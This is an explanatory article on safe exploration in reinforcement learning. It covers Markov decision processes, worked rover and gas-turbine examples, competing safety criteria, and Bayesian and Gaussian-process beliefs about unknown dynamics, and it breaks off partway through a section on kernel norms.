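# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: backup policies, exploration bonuses and beliefs about unknown dynamics

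## Why learning by trial and error can be unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things and observing what follows. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over time it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to play Atari games from the screen image alone. A bad move in these games can at worst lose the game, but a bad action can break a robot or a gas turbine, and an agent may have to take that action to find out that it is bad. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the experience that learning requires without doing damage.

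*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a doctoral thesis on learning robots, separates two sources of unsafe behaviour. The first is a wrong objective, which would make the agent misbehave even if it knew its surroundings perfectly. The second is an unknown environment, where the designers may know exactly what counts as harm but nobody knows which actions lead to it. A drone can therefore crash even when "crash" is defined perfectly. Safe exploration deals with this second source.

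### A rover at the edge of a crater

A planetary rover, for example, can drive down slopes that it cannot drive back up. The Mars Science Laboratory stays upright on slopes of 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) used these limits for a simulated rover in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They divided a height map of real Martian terrain into squares 20 metres wide and let the rover cross from one square to the next wherever the slope was between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up.

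The standard mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. The *state* s is the square where the rover stands. An *action* a is an attempt to move to a neighbouring square. The *dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the rover got there.

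A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its *value* in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The same quantity satisfies a recursion. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus γ times the average value of the state where that step ends:

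V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rover earns 1 point for each day it works on the rim of a crater. If it drives in, it earns 3 points on the first day for a rare rock and nothing afterwards, because the wall is too steep to climb. With γ = 0.9, staying on the rim is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and driving in is worth 3. If the wall were gentle enough for the rover to climb out on the second day, driving in would be worth 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1, so the better choice depends on how steep the wall is.

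The discount factor can also make a rover that maximises value drive into the crater for good, even with a perfect map. This happens at γ = 0.5, where the rim is worth only 2. Losing the rover lowers value only by the future points it would have earned, which is one reason researchers usually state safety as a separate requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel interpret the discount more concretely. Their setting for Mars, γ = 0.999, corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step that the operators recall the rover.

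### Exploring without a map

When the agent doesn't know p, it has to balance exploiting (taking the action that looks best on present evidence) against exploring (trying another action to learn from the result). It needs both, because an agent that only exploits may never discover a better course of action, and one that only explores never uses what it has found.

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to estimate the dynamics and plans with that estimate, revising both the estimate and the plan as data come in. *Model-free* methods instead adjust the policy, or an estimate of its value, directly from observed rewards. Engineers have long done something similar to model-based learning in two stages, first measuring the system and then designing the controller. As Berkenkamp points out, the two-stage approach earns little reward during the measuring and has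 to learn about the whole system, including parts that the task will never use. A model is attractive for safety because it allows the agent to predict where an action leads before taking it, but an early model, built on little data, may predict wrongly.

Classical exploration methods don't take any of this into account. The simplest, called epsilon-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Suppose the rover is on the crater rim with ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, one of them over the edge. Random choice alone gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of going over at each step, and a 92 per cent chance over a hundred steps on the rim. The R-MAX algorithm explores more deliberately, by treating unfamiliar actions as though they gave the highest possible reward. If the crater is unexplored and the top reward is 3 points, R-MAX can value the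 crater at 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30, against 10 for the familiar rim, so the rover drives in.

Yet R-MAX and related algorithms have been proven to learn efficiently. Each visit to an unfamiliar state teaches the agent something, so an agent that keeps favouring rarely visited states eventually has little left to learn. This only works if the agent can still reach the remaining states. The proofs therefore tend to assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other and so can recover from any mistake. A helicopter that cannot fly again after a crash violates this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that papers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, even though it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

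When an environment is not ergodic, for example because it has many drops that the agent can't climb back up, unrestricted exploration can be inefficient as well as unsafe. In a Mars simulation, the unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater. A version that had to be able to return to its starting point with probability 0.98 learned more than twice as much about the terrain in the same 15,000 steps, measured by the drop in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of its height map. The comparison covers one small area of Mars, but the same pattern appeared in randomly generated grid worlds, where the safety constraint raised the share of squares that the agent uncovered.

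Damage can also become inevitable well before it is visible. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) simulates a gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but can make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming ruins the turbine. The fuel setting ranges from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.05 per step. Apart from a small minimum level, each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel setting, so the humming grows whenever the setting is above one half. A reward below −1 represents damage.

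At a fuel setting of 0.95 and a humming level of 4, the turbine can no longer be saved, but an agent that judged danger by its latest reward would not notice. By the paper's formula, arriving there earns a reward of about 3.0, far above the 1.166 that the best policy averages. The controller's best option is then to cut fuel as fast as it can, but the humming still climbs to 7.2 and then 12.2, and the reward falls to about −2.9 on the second step.

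Designers of real systems often avoid the problem by hand-coding safe behaviour. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot helicopter with a fixed collision-avoidance routine that overrides the learned policy near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They argue that nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid. They also doubt that cleverer exploration would help by itself, because a method that follows one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than scattered random actions if the plan is bad.

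### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure what an action will do for two reasons. First, the system itself may be random. If the rover's wheels sometimes slip on sand, two runs from the same spot with the same commands can end differently, and more data won't change that. This is called *inherent* or *aleatoric* uncertainty. Second, the agent may have too little data. For example, the slope behind the next ridge has a definite angle that the rover could measure but has not yet measured. This is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and it shrinks as the agent observes more.

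Uncertainty about the terrain and randomness in the outcome of a move pose different safety problems, even when the probability of failure is the same. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, a square can have any of five heights with equal probability, and the agent can climb only one level at a time. The way back from one move crosses a square the agent has not yet seen, and one of the five heights would block it, so the chance of getting back is 0.8. On a sandy slope where each attempt to climb fails with probability 0.2, a rover can try again, and the chance that five attempts in a row all fail is about 3 in 10,000. Trying again doesn't help with the unseen square, because a height that blocks the agent once will block it every time. However, the agent may be able to look at the square from somewhere else before it moves, while looking at the sand doesn't make the climb any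 more likely to succeed.

These cases look the same in a model that records only "80 per cent", so safe exploration methods separately track what the agent does not know. This is also why such learning typically starts cautiously. As Berkenkamp describes it, a flying robot first hovers, then flies slowly enough to stop for any obstacle, and speeds up only after the data have reduced its uncertainty.

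### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

A claim that a learning method is "safe" may refer to the final policy or to everything the agent did while learning it. In a simulator only the final policy matters, because simulated crashes do no damage. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) points out that physical plants and large software systems have no separate training environment, so the agent has to behave acceptably from early on. The paper describes some published methods that let the agent break constraints during training but produce a policy that satisfies them, and others that have learned a task without any violations.

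An agent can be much safer at the end of training than it was while learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei measured both in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe contacts, with a limit on the total cost per episode (one run of the task from start to reset). They recorded how far the final policy exceeded that limit and the average cost over the whole of training. The baseline was PPO, a widely used algorithm, which ignored the costs. A version of PPO with a penalty that adapts to the violations reduced the final excess to 2.6 per cent of the baseline, but its cost over the whole of training was still 24.5 per cent of the baseline. Some of that training cost was within the permitted limit, so the second figure overstates the violations. Even so, the final policy alone would make the method look much safer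 than it was during training. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to respect the limit throughout training, did worse on both measures, at 59 and 65 per cent respectively.

Training in simulation and deploying only the resulting policy is sensible when the simulator is faithful. But when Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed physical properties of the simulated bodies, such as the length of a pole or the friction of a joint, fully trained policies failed completely in many instances. A slightly inaccurate simulator can therefore produce a policy that fails on the real machine, so the agent has to keep learning there. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tolerate mediocre performance during learning but require the safety constraint to hold in every episode, a standard that much of the field would accept.

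### From gas turbines to race cars

Researchers had studied risk in reinforcement learning since the 1990s, but Hans and colleagues observed in 2008 that earlier methods either assumed known dynamics or allowed some undesirable states during exploration. They proposed combining a learned estimate of danger with a backup policy, a trusted controller that takes over in unfamiliar territory. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety in terms of the probability that the agent could still return to its starting state. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among the concrete problems of AI safety, calling it arguably the most studied of those they discussed, and asked for a suite of toy environments with varied pitfalls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provided some small environments of this kind, and two leading agents of the day did not perform satisfactorily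 on them. Larger suites followed in 2019 and 2020. By 2026 Wendl and colleagues could train a small remote-controlled race car directly on the track, at 60 control decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

Safety Gym is one of two test suites that recur in the experiments. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced it with the aim of developing agents that are safe "even while learning". In its 18 environments, a simulated robot (a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker) must reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Hazards such as forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles incur a cost separate from the reward, and their layout changes at random with every episode.

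The Real-World RL suite (RWRL) of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues uses four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid walk. It adds delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing physical properties to imitate the problems of real machines. It also tracks safety constraints, such as limits on the cart's position or a joint's speed, and the experimenter can tighten or loosen each one with a single setting.

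## What it means for exploration to be safe

The two test suites contain different kinds of safety requirement. A limit on a joint's speed applies at every moment, whereas Safety Gym adds up the cost of unsafe contacts over an episode and tolerates a certain total. A policy can therefore count as safe in one paper and unsafe in another. Most researchers use one of four criteria, or a combination of them:

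- The agent never enters a forbidden state.
- The probability that it ever enters one stays below a limit.
- Its expected total cost stays within a budget.
- It keeps a way back to a home state, which works with at least a stated probability.

The table applies these criteria to four invented policies for a rover whose episodes last 1,000 steps. Crashing, hitting an instrument and being in a no-go zone count as forbidden states. The probability of entering one must not exceed 2 per cent per episode, the budget is 1, and the rover must be able to return with a probability of 98 per cent.

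| Policy | Never forbidden | Probability at most 2% | Expected cost at most 1 | Return at least 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in one episode out of 200, at a cost of 100 | No | Yes (0.5%) | Yes (0.5) | Yes (99.5%) |
| Brushes against an instrument in every second episode, at a cost of 1 | No | No (50%) | Yes (0.5) | Yes (100%) |
| Strays into a no-go zone in one episode out of 100 and spends 500 steps there, at a cost of 1 each | No | Yes (1%) | No (5) | Yes (100%) |
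| Drives on its first step into a flat, harmless crater that it cannot leave | Yes | Yes (0%) | Yes (0) | No (0%) |

No two criteria agree on all four policies.

### Never entering a forbidden state

The strictest criterion is that s_t, the state at step t, belongs to a safe set at every step:

s_t ∈ S_safe for every t

Designers sometimes know the safe set in advance. For example, they might forbid a drone from exceeding a pitch angle of 50 degrees (Wachi and Sui, 2020, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). A Mars rover, however, has to learn which ground is safe. Wachi and Sui therefore give every state a safety value g(s), which the agent can measure only with noise, and require g(s_t) ≥ h at every step, where h is a fixed threshold.

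The agent needs some prior knowledge to satisfy this. Wachi and Sui assume that it starts in a set of states known to be safe, because otherwise it would have no safe first action. They also assume that nearby states have similar safety values, so the agent can use a measurement at one state to estimate the safety of those around it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on both assumptions, even though its agent knows exactly where each action leads.

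Because the requirement covers every future step, it also excludes states from which harm is inevitable, such as the gas turbine at a humming level of 4. An agent that checked only whether the next state was itself harmful could still enter one of these states.

The criterion suits harms so serious that they must never happen even once. However, it treats a scratch the same as a crash if both are forbidden. A random system may also have no policy that satisfies it. For example, Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in the dynamics, which can push the system into any region of its state space with a tiny probability, whatever the agent does. The designers then have to accept some chance of failure.

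### Limiting the probability of failure

The second criterion limits that chance over a whole run of T steps:

Pr( s_t ∈ S_safe for all t = 0, …, T ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the *failure probability* and 1 − ε is the *safety level*. Papers use δ for either. In Moldovan and Abbeel's work, δ is a safety level, so 0.98 is strict. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses δ for the failure probability, so the equally strict value is 0.02.

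The words "for all t" must be inside the probability, so that it measures the chance of staying safe at every step. If each step were only required to be safe with probability 0.98, and failures at different steps were independent, an agent could meet the requirement and still survive 1,000 steps only about twice in a billion attempts.

The *union bound* gives a way to get from single steps to a whole run. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

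Pr( failure at some step ) ≤ Pr( failure at step 0 ) + … + Pr( failure at step T )

If the probability of failure is at most 0.00001 per step, the probability of failure over 2,000 steps is at most 0.02. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead fix the failure probability for the whole run and divide it among the steps. For a simulated hopping robot, they allow 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, which guarantees a safety level of only 0.90. The robot recorded no failures at the end of training, but a backup policy was in control at every step.

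If the tolerance is 0.00001 at every step, the tolerances sum to 1 after 100,000 steps and no longer guarantee anything. A guarantee for an endless run needs tolerances that shrink, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8, …, which add up to ε.

The union bound holds even when failures are related, but it can then greatly overstate the risk. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the rover has misjudged a slope, in which case it would slip on every crossing. Each of ten crossings has a 2 per cent chance of failure, and the bound adds these up to 20 per cent. The true chance of at least one failure is still 2 per cent, because all ten failures have the same cause.

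The limit also has to be defined over a stated period. A 2 per cent failure probability per episode, for example, gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes. Designers also cannot easily confirm by testing that a system meets a low limit. They would need about 150 episodes in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 2 per cent, and a failure during the test would do the damage they want to avoid.

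This criterion depends only on whether a harm occurs, so it suits harms that end the run, such as a collision, but not harms that grow with time. For example, it counts one step in a no-go zone the same as 500.

### Keeping expected cost within a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a) to the ordinary decision problem. The cost is zero for harmless actions and positive for harmful ones. If r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the budget, the task is to

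maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Wendl and colleagues apply this budget to every learning episode. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but they leave out the discount factor and add up costs over a fixed number of steps.

The budget limits the average cost over everything that might happen in an episode. A policy that causes a harm of 100 once in 200 episodes has an expected cost of 0.5, so it meets a budget of 1. It could cause the harm twice as often, about ten times in 1,000 episodes, and still comply. In Vignola and colleagues' work, a guarantee "with high probability" refers to the chance that the expected cost is within the budget, despite the agent's imperfect knowledge of the dynamics, so a single episode can still far exceed the budget.

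Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a harm of 1 at step 500 adds 0.0066 to the total, so a policy certain to cause it would stay within a budget of 0.02.

Without discounting, a budget can also limit the probability of failure. If each step in a forbidden state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the expected number of forbidden steps. By the union bound, the probability of at least one forbidden step is at most this number. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to show that the budget is a conservative substitute for the probability limit. A budget of 0.02 ensures a failure probability of at most 2 per cent. It also rejects some policies that meet the 2 per cent limit, including the one in the table that rarely enters the no-go zone but then stays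 for 500 steps.

Averaging the risk over steps instead of adding it up loses the guarantee. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability limit with a requirement that the agent be safe often enough on average, because standard learning algorithms can optimise for that requirement. An average of 98 per cent would let a rover spend 20 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a forbidden state. The paper therefore adds a safety margin large enough to restore the original limit up to a chosen number of steps.

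### The case for and against expected cost

One reason for the popularity of CMDPs is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. For any penalty weight λ, and with the same discount factor for both,

(expected reward) − λ × (expected cost) = expected total of r − λc

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore maximise the right-hand side, and the designer or a second algorithm can raise λ until the policy meets the budget. A limit on the probability of failure doesn't split up like this, because it depends on the whole trajectory. Mestres and colleagues have still trained policies against such limits and run them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that their implementation doesn't meet all the assumptions of their theory.

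A CMDP can also represent degrees of harm, with a cost of 1 for a scratch and 100 for a crash. Wendl and colleagues value the separation of cost from reward because it stops an agent from earning a high score through harmful behaviour. They also point out that the framework can express several other notions of safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) uses it to ban certain states, giving each one a cost high enough to push the expected future cost from that state over the threshold. An agent that keeps its expected future cost below the threshold in every state it visits therefore never enters a forbidden one.

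Goodall and Belardinelli consider CMDP methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical work because these methods guarantee safety only on average. They compared their own method with Constrained Policy Optimization and a penalised version of PPO. In one obstacle task, penalised PPO earned the highest return, 34.2, but its final policy was never safe. Their own method was always safe and earned 22.9, while Constrained Policy Optimization was safe with probability 0.94 and earned 15.3.

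These numbers are weaker evidence against expected cost than they look. A policy that fails in every episode would also break any budget of less than one expected failure, so the penalised PPO's result may be due to the algorithm or the budget it was given. As Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, their method also started with a backup policy and a region where that policy was known to be safe, which the other two methods lacked. The objection to averaging doesn't depend on the experiment, because the policy with a harm of 100 meets its budget and so counts as safe under the definition.

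Several methods make the budget stricter while still using costs. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step, so a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) considers replacing the average with *conditional value at risk*, the average over only the worst cases. The policy that causes a harm of 100 once in 200 episodes has an average cost of 50 over its worst 1 per cent of episodes, which is far over the budget.

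The strictest version requires every episode to stay within the budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A budget fits this problem because energy use adds up over a trip, but limiting only the average use would not be enough, since a car that used exactly one full battery on average could run out on half its trips.

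Expected cost is best suited to small harms that recur over many episodes, such as wear or light contacts, where the total harm is roughly the average multiplied by the number of episodes. Stricter constraints usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, and there is little reason to accept that loss when no single episode can do much damage.

### Keeping a way back

A rover that drives into a flat, harmless crater it cannot leave meets all the criteria so far, but it will never explore anything else. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety by the ability to return.

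The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an *outbound policy* π_o. At a random *recall time* T the operators end the trip, and the agent switches to a *return policy* π_r. It doesn't know the true dynamics P, but it has a *belief* β, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r for which

E_{P∼β} E_{π_o, P} [ Pr( π_r reaches s₀ from s_T | P ) ] ≥ δ

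The innermost term is the probability that the agent gets home from wherever it is when recalled, if the dynamics are P. The next average is over what may happen before the recall and when the recall comes. The outermost average is over the agent's uncertainty about P. If a rover can certainly get home in four out of five equally probable worlds, and never in the fifth, the result is 0.8.

The agent has to choose π_r before any of the averages are taken, so it must use the same return policy for all the worlds in its belief.

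The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, which creates the same weakness as discounting. Suppose γ = 0.999 and a rover plans to drive into a crater it can't leave at step 3,000, but could always get home before then. The recall comes before step 3,000 in about 95 per cent of cases, so the plan meets a safety level of 0.95. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent makes a new plan at every step, so it would detect the danger as it approached the rim.

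This criterion suits an agent whose main danger is getting stuck or running out of fuel away from home. It also helps when designers can't list every hazard but know one safe place. On its own, it allows damage on the way and lets the agent take arbitrarily long to return. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version with a deadline for the return, and their method can combine it with a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set. Wachi and Sui also combine the two ideas. Their agent enters a new state only if the state is safe with high probability and has a safe path back to states the agent has already certified.

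### Simpler definitions that fail

Whether a state or action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy, so labelling each one safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones may not work. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. Neither label would be right for the action or the state they share. Similarly, suppose a rover has a 10 per cent chance of falling each time it crosses a ledge. One trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.81 and two such trips succeed with probability 0.66, so a safety level of 0.8 allows one trip but not two. Labels work better in Wachi and Sui's setting, where the same action in the same state always has the same result and a crossing that is safe once is safe every time.

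Under the formal criterion, the agent must use the same return policy in every possible world, because it doesn't know which one it is in. In Moldovan and Abbeel's second example, the agent can travel from S to B, and two worlds are equally probable. The way back is through U in one and through L in the other. If a wrong turn is final, no policy can do better than a 50 per cent chance of getting home, so the trip fails the criterion at any safety level above one half. Under a weaker definition, which requires only that each world has some return policy, the trip would count as certainly safe.

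The third definition averages the possible dynamics and checks safety under that average. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. Under the average dynamics, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting up within ten attempts. Its real chance is 50 per cent however often it tries, because averaging treats uncertainty about the slope as randomness in each attempt. In the simulated exploration of Mars, a safety constraint based on average dynamics, set at 0.98, performed as badly as exploration with no safety constraint.

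### Why a safe trip is hard to verify

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether a policy with a given safety level exists. A fast algorithm that always answered this question correctly could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, including 3SAT, the problem on which they base their proof.

A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example:

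(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

The proof turns this formula into a map. The agent's home is D, and it can move from there to S. To get back from S, it has to cross one column of states for each clause, passing through one state per column. The first column contains the states A, B and C, and the second contains "not A", B and "not C". The agent can leave a state only if that state's label is true. It doesn't know the values of the variables, and its belief gives every combination of values the same probability.

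A return policy that chooses A in the first column and "not A" in the second never gets home, because both can't be true. One that chooses B in both columns gets home in half of the possible worlds. In general, some return policy can succeed exactly when some choice of values makes every clause true. With m variables, each combination of values has probability 1/2^m, so the best return policy succeeds with at least that probability if the formula has a solution and never succeeds if it doesn't. Anyone who could quickly tell these two cases apart could quickly solve 3SAT.

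The published proof concerns the policy of going to S and waiting there for the recall. But the map also lets the agent stay home at D, which is trivially safe. So, strictly, the argument shows that it is hard to check whether a given trip is safe. If the agent has to leave home on its first step, the argument also shows that it is hard to decide whether a safe policy exists.

The difficulty arises because one unknown, such as the value of A, affects several places at once. If each state's value were independent, the agent could multiply the probabilities along each route and find the best one by ordinary planning. But Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safe exploration usually needs dependence between states, because it lets an agent learn about a place before going there. They therefore keep this dependence in the belief and replace the exact probability of return with a lower bound that is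 quick to compute. As a result, the agent sometimes turns down a trip that would have been safe.

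## How an agent represents its belief about the dynamics

With the simplest kind of belief, the agent keeps a separate tally of outcomes for each state-action pair, so what it learns about one pair doesn't change its predictions for any other.

### Counting outcomes

An agent with a finite number of states can learn the dynamics by counting outcomes. Suppose a rover tries to cross a patch of sand and either gets across or slips back. The rover doesn't know p, the probability of getting across. Before its first attempt, it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so a graph of its belief is a flat line at height 1.

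Bayes' rule multiplies the height at each p by the probability of the observed outcome under that p, then rescales the curve so the area under it is 1. A success has probability p, so one success turns the flat line into 2p, and eight in a row turn it into 9p⁸. A failure would multiply the curve by 1 − p instead.

These curves are examples of the *Dirichlet distribution*, which needs only one number per outcome. For m outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, p_m and counts α₁, …, α_m, the height of the curve is proportional to

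p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_m^(α_m − 1)

The flat line corresponds to counts of 1 success and 1 failure. Every observation adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred, so eight successes change the counts from (1, 1) to (9, 1). The predicted probability of an outcome is its share of the total count, so the predicted probability of success rises from 1/2 to 9/10.

The total count shows how much evidence supports the prediction. With counts of 9 and 1, the standard deviation of p is 0.09, and there is a 13 per cent chance that p is below 0.8. With counts of 90 and 10, the prediction is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.03. The standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, while the 10 per cent chance of slipping is aleatoric uncertainty.

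*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this kind of belief for safe exploration, with one Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action. The update is exact and takes little computation, but in a large state space the prior counts can outweigh the data. Dearden and colleagues (1999), in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, warn that an agent may need many examples to recognise that most next states are highly unlikely. For example, suppose a map has 1,000 squares and each starts with a count of 1. After an action has led to the same square 100 times in a row, the agent still assigns a probability of only 9 per cent to that outcome the next time.

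### Why the belief must link different states

Keeping separate counts for each state and action assumes that their outcome probabilities are independent of one another, as *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) states explicitly. Suppose a rover with this belief comes to a ledge it has never tried. Its counts there are (1, 1), so it predicts a 50 per cent chance of surviving, however many similar ledges it has driven over. At a safety level of 0.98 it would always refuse to cross, because only driving over the ledge could change its prediction. A designer could start the counts at (99, 1), but then the rover would drive over any ledge, including a cliff, based only on the designer's guess.

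An agent cannot be safe if it can learn about a cliff only by stepping off it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, because the agent has to apply what it knows to unvisited states that may be unsafe. The paper assumes continuity, so a small change in state or action leads to only a small change in the result.

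A belief based on counts can also link different places, so that experience in one changes the predictions for others. If the designer assumes that all sand is alike, every patch can share one pair of counts, and eight successful crossings raise the predicted chance of success on all sand to 0.9. But if some of the sand is softer, the prediction there will be too high. The links in Moldovan and Abbeel's Martian map are more detailed, because the height of one square affects the moves into and out of it from every side.

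### Gaussian processes

Positions, speeds and joint angles vary continuously, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and a table of counts would stay nearly empty. A *Gaussian process* avoids this problem by defining a probability distribution over functions. The unknown function f takes a state and an action as its input z and returns one coordinate of the next state, so a system with six coordinates needs six such functions. Goodall and Belardinelli use Gaussian processes in their safety check to predict the change in each coordinate rather than its next value.

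The *kernel* k(z, z′) links different inputs. It is the covariance that the designer assumes between f(z) and f(z′) before seeing any data. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ² )

which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose the agent has tried n inputs and recorded the results in a list y, with measurement noise of variance v. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the inputs it has tried, and k_n(z) the list of kernel values between each of them and a new input z. If the agent expects f to be zero before seeing any data, its belief about f(z) is a normal distribution with mean and variance

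μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k_n(z)

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value, k(z, z), and falls by an amount that depends on how closely z is related to the inputs already tried.

With a single measurement y at z₁, the matrix is just the number 1 + v, and the formulas reduce to

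μ₁(z) = k(z, z₁) y / (1 + v) and σ₁²(z) = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + v)

For example, let f be the distance in centimetres by which loose ground pushes a rover sideways at each point along a hillside. The length scale is 1 metre and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so v = 0.01. The rover measures a push of 0.8 at one point.

| Distance from the measurement | Kernel value | Mean | Standard deviation |
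|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 m | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 m | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1 m | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 m | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 3 m | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At 3 metres the belief is practically the same as before the measurement, so the rover's estimate for distant ground is still uncertain and has a large standard deviation.

### How much a measurement can teach

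The measured value y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. The agent can therefore work out before a trip how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected drop in the entropy of the belief. For one more measurement at z, it is

½ ln( 1 + σ_n²(z) / v )

The first measurement on the hillside has a gain of 2.31. A second measurement at the same spot would add only 0.34, because it would mostly average out noise. One taken half a metre away would add 1.59, and one taken three metres away would add 2.31, because the rover has no data about that ground yet.

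The total gain from n measurements is ½ ln det(I + K/v), where det is the determinant. The *maximum information gain* γ_n is the largest total that any choice of n inputs could achieve, so it describes how much there is to learn under a given kernel. Berkenkamp explains that γ_n grows more slowly than n for many common kernels. The average gain per measurement then falls towards zero, and the agent eventually has little left to learn. To prove that their algorithm finishes exploring after a finite number of episodes, Vignola and colleagues need the stronger condition that the cube of γ_n grows more slowly than n.

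### From a belief to a plausible set

A belief assigns a probability to every possibility. A *plausible set* only separates the dynamics models that are still consistent with the data from those that are not. With a Gaussian process, the designer can construct it from the mean, the standard deviation and a *confidence multiplier* β_n:

F_n = { f : |f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z) for every z }

An agent with a belief can average over models, but the average can be good even when a rare outcome is disastrous. An agent with a set of plausible models can instead check the worst one, but it can't tell how likely that model is.

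The model is *calibrated* if the true dynamics belong to the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the largest allowed probability that the bounds fail. The bounds must hold simultaneously for all inputs and after every measurement. Multiplying the standard deviation by 2 is not enough, because this covers about 95 per cent of a normal distribution only at a single input. At 100 inputs with independent errors, the chance that all the true values lie within two standard deviations is less than 1 per cent.

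To find a sufficient multiplier, researchers assume that the true function is not too rough for the kernel. They consider functions built by adding up copies of the kernel centred on different inputs:

f(z) = a₁ k(z, z₁) + a₂ k(z, z₂) + …

The size of such a function is its *norm* ‖f‖, where ‖f‖² is the sum of a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs i and j. The space of functions with a finite norm is the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The norm limits how fast a function can change:

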